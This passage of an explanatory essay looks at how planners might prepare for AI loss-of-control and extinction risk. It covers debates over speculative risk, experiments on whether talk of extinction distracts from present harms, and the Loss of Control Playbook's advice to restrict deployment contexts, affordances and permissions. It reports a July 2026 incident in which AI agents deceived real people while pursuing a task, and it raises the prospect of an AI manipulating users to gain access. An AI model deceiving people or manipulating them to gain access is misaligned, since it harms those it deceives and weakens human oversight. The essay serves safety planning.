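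People can also read too much into an experiment. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes, credited the animals with human traits and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urge AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

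Their warning is a good reason not to infer from the July 2026 incident that the agents wanted power. But it doesn't justify dismissing the incident, because the agents' actions against real people are documented and the later replays were much better evidence than anecdotes.

Publishing detailed scenarios could also help somebody cause the disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore describe general causes and defensive questions, and leave out methods. Individual caution may not be enough, because each author decides separately. If ten people independently discover the same dangerous detail, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) notes that sensible people can allow for this problem without talking to each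 other, much as careful bidders lower their bids because the winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize. An author who knows that others have probably kept quiet should likewise demand a stronger reason to publish. Planners rarely need the dangerous details, since they can decide to restrict an AI's access to a laboratory without knowing exactly what it might do there.

### Preparing for a risk that may not exist

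Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different basis for planning in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to be a normal technology, and they argue that if it is, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk.

Resilience appeals to planners because it doesn't depend on guessing which AI system will fail or why. Hospital backups, for example, would help after a cyberattack no matter who launched it. But resilience protects much better against disasters people can recover from than against extinction or a permanent takeover. It also has to be in place before the disaster, and governments have been reluctant to invest in it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

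*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of Carlsmith's reviewers. It rejects the idea that planners can put "speculative" risks in a separate, lower-priority category, and the view that people shouldn't prepare for risks until they are more immediate.

A list can help planners see how speculative each capability is. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish things researchers have observed, plausible extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes. An AI deceiving real people while pursuing a task has belonged to the first group since 2026, while an AI keeping control of a country is at best an extrapolation. A planner could reasonably spend most of a budget on what people have observed and some of it on cheap preparations for what they haven't.

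The debate has also produced predictions that capability tests can check. *AI is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing both abilities, so the same tests could inform people who disagree about superintelligence. Using the tests this way is better than adding up their scores to estimate how close a takeover is.

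Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further, arguing that the unknowns grow so quickly that planning around distant forecasts is impractical. The essay then considers what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to become a real possibility. Answering that question means listing prerequisites, even if only to show how far away they are.

### Does extinction talk distract people?

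Some critics think the exercise takes attention away from harms that AI is already causing. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but recommends dealing with more urgent harms first, especially as researchers have limited resources.

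Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

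| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

People who read about existential risks became somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

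Throughout, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that reading about extinction doesn't systematically distract people from immediate harms.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about budgets. A participant can rate two problems as very serious, but a ministry that hires an expert on AI takeover may be unable to hire one on discrimination. Reading five headlines is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage or lobbying. To test the critics' main worry, researchers would have to track where money, staff and legislators' time went as attention to extinction grew. Planners can reduce the conflict by choosing work that serves both purposes, such as requiring companies to report serious AI incidents.

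### What to restrict while nobody knows the thresholds

The *Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research published in November 2025, is for planners who can't wait for a better list. The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Four of those ended in extinction, but the researchers point out that this may exaggerate how concrete such scenarios are. The damage from extinction is easy to estimate because everything is lost, so an author can do it without the harder work of explaining how extinction happens.

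They also found no agreement on which capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up each one, or how much of each would be dangerous. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether an AI must be able to copy itself autonomously to pose this kind of risk. No one knows how to account for several moderate capabilities that become dangerous together. The paper therefore recommends acting on things that people can control directly.

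One is the deployment context, meaning where an AI is used and for what. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army poses a very different risk from one that helps choose targets. Stix and colleagues suggest particular caution in critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research, and want planners to check whether a failure could spread from one system to others. They would rule out some uses whatever the benefits, such as giving an AI direct control of nuclear weapons.

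The others are affordances, such as an internet connection, and permissions, which determine what the AI may do with them. An AI with access to a social media site, for example, might have permission to read posts but not to write any. Stix and colleagues advise planners to:

- give the AI only the affordances its task requires, after considering every action each one would make possible
- keep permissions to the minimum the task needs, which is already standard practice in computer security
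- weigh the benefit of each permission against the human oversight it would remove
- allow for the possibility that a more advanced AI could manipulate users into giving it more of both

This advice would have helped in July 2026. If the UK AI Security Institute had limited its agents to a few approved sites, the agents would have had much less opportunity to deceive strangers, whatever their capabilities or goals.

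Restrictions like these only work where someone applies them, so they do little about a criminal who steals a model and gives it every permission it can use. Planners also still need to understand capabilities, because a planner who considers "every action" a tool makes possible needs some idea of what the AI could do with it. A list of dangerous capabilities is useful here, even without thresholds, because planners can use it to find things they might otherwise overlook.

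Stix and colleagues expect the restrictions to become harder to maintain, because restrictions make AI less useful and companies and governments will have strong reasons to loosen them as AI improves. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control. A misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction could then cause that loss of control. They argue that most paths from this state eventually end badly, though they don't estimate how likely any of them is.

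The risk of eventually losing control depends on whether safety keeps improving. If the chance of losing control stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the yearly chance started at 1 percent and then halved every year, the total chance would never exceed 2 percent. People could therefore live with dangerous AI systems for a long time without disaster, but safeguards would have to improve faster than the danger grew.

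For that period, Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that officials can easily put into effect, clear rules about which deployments are acceptable, and close monitoring by both people and AI. They also want tests before each deployment that match the threats in that setting. The operator of a power grid, for instance, would work out which capabilities an AI would need to black out the region from the position it was about to be given, and test for them. This is a much smaller task than listing what an AI would need to cause human extinction, and the operator could check most of the answers.
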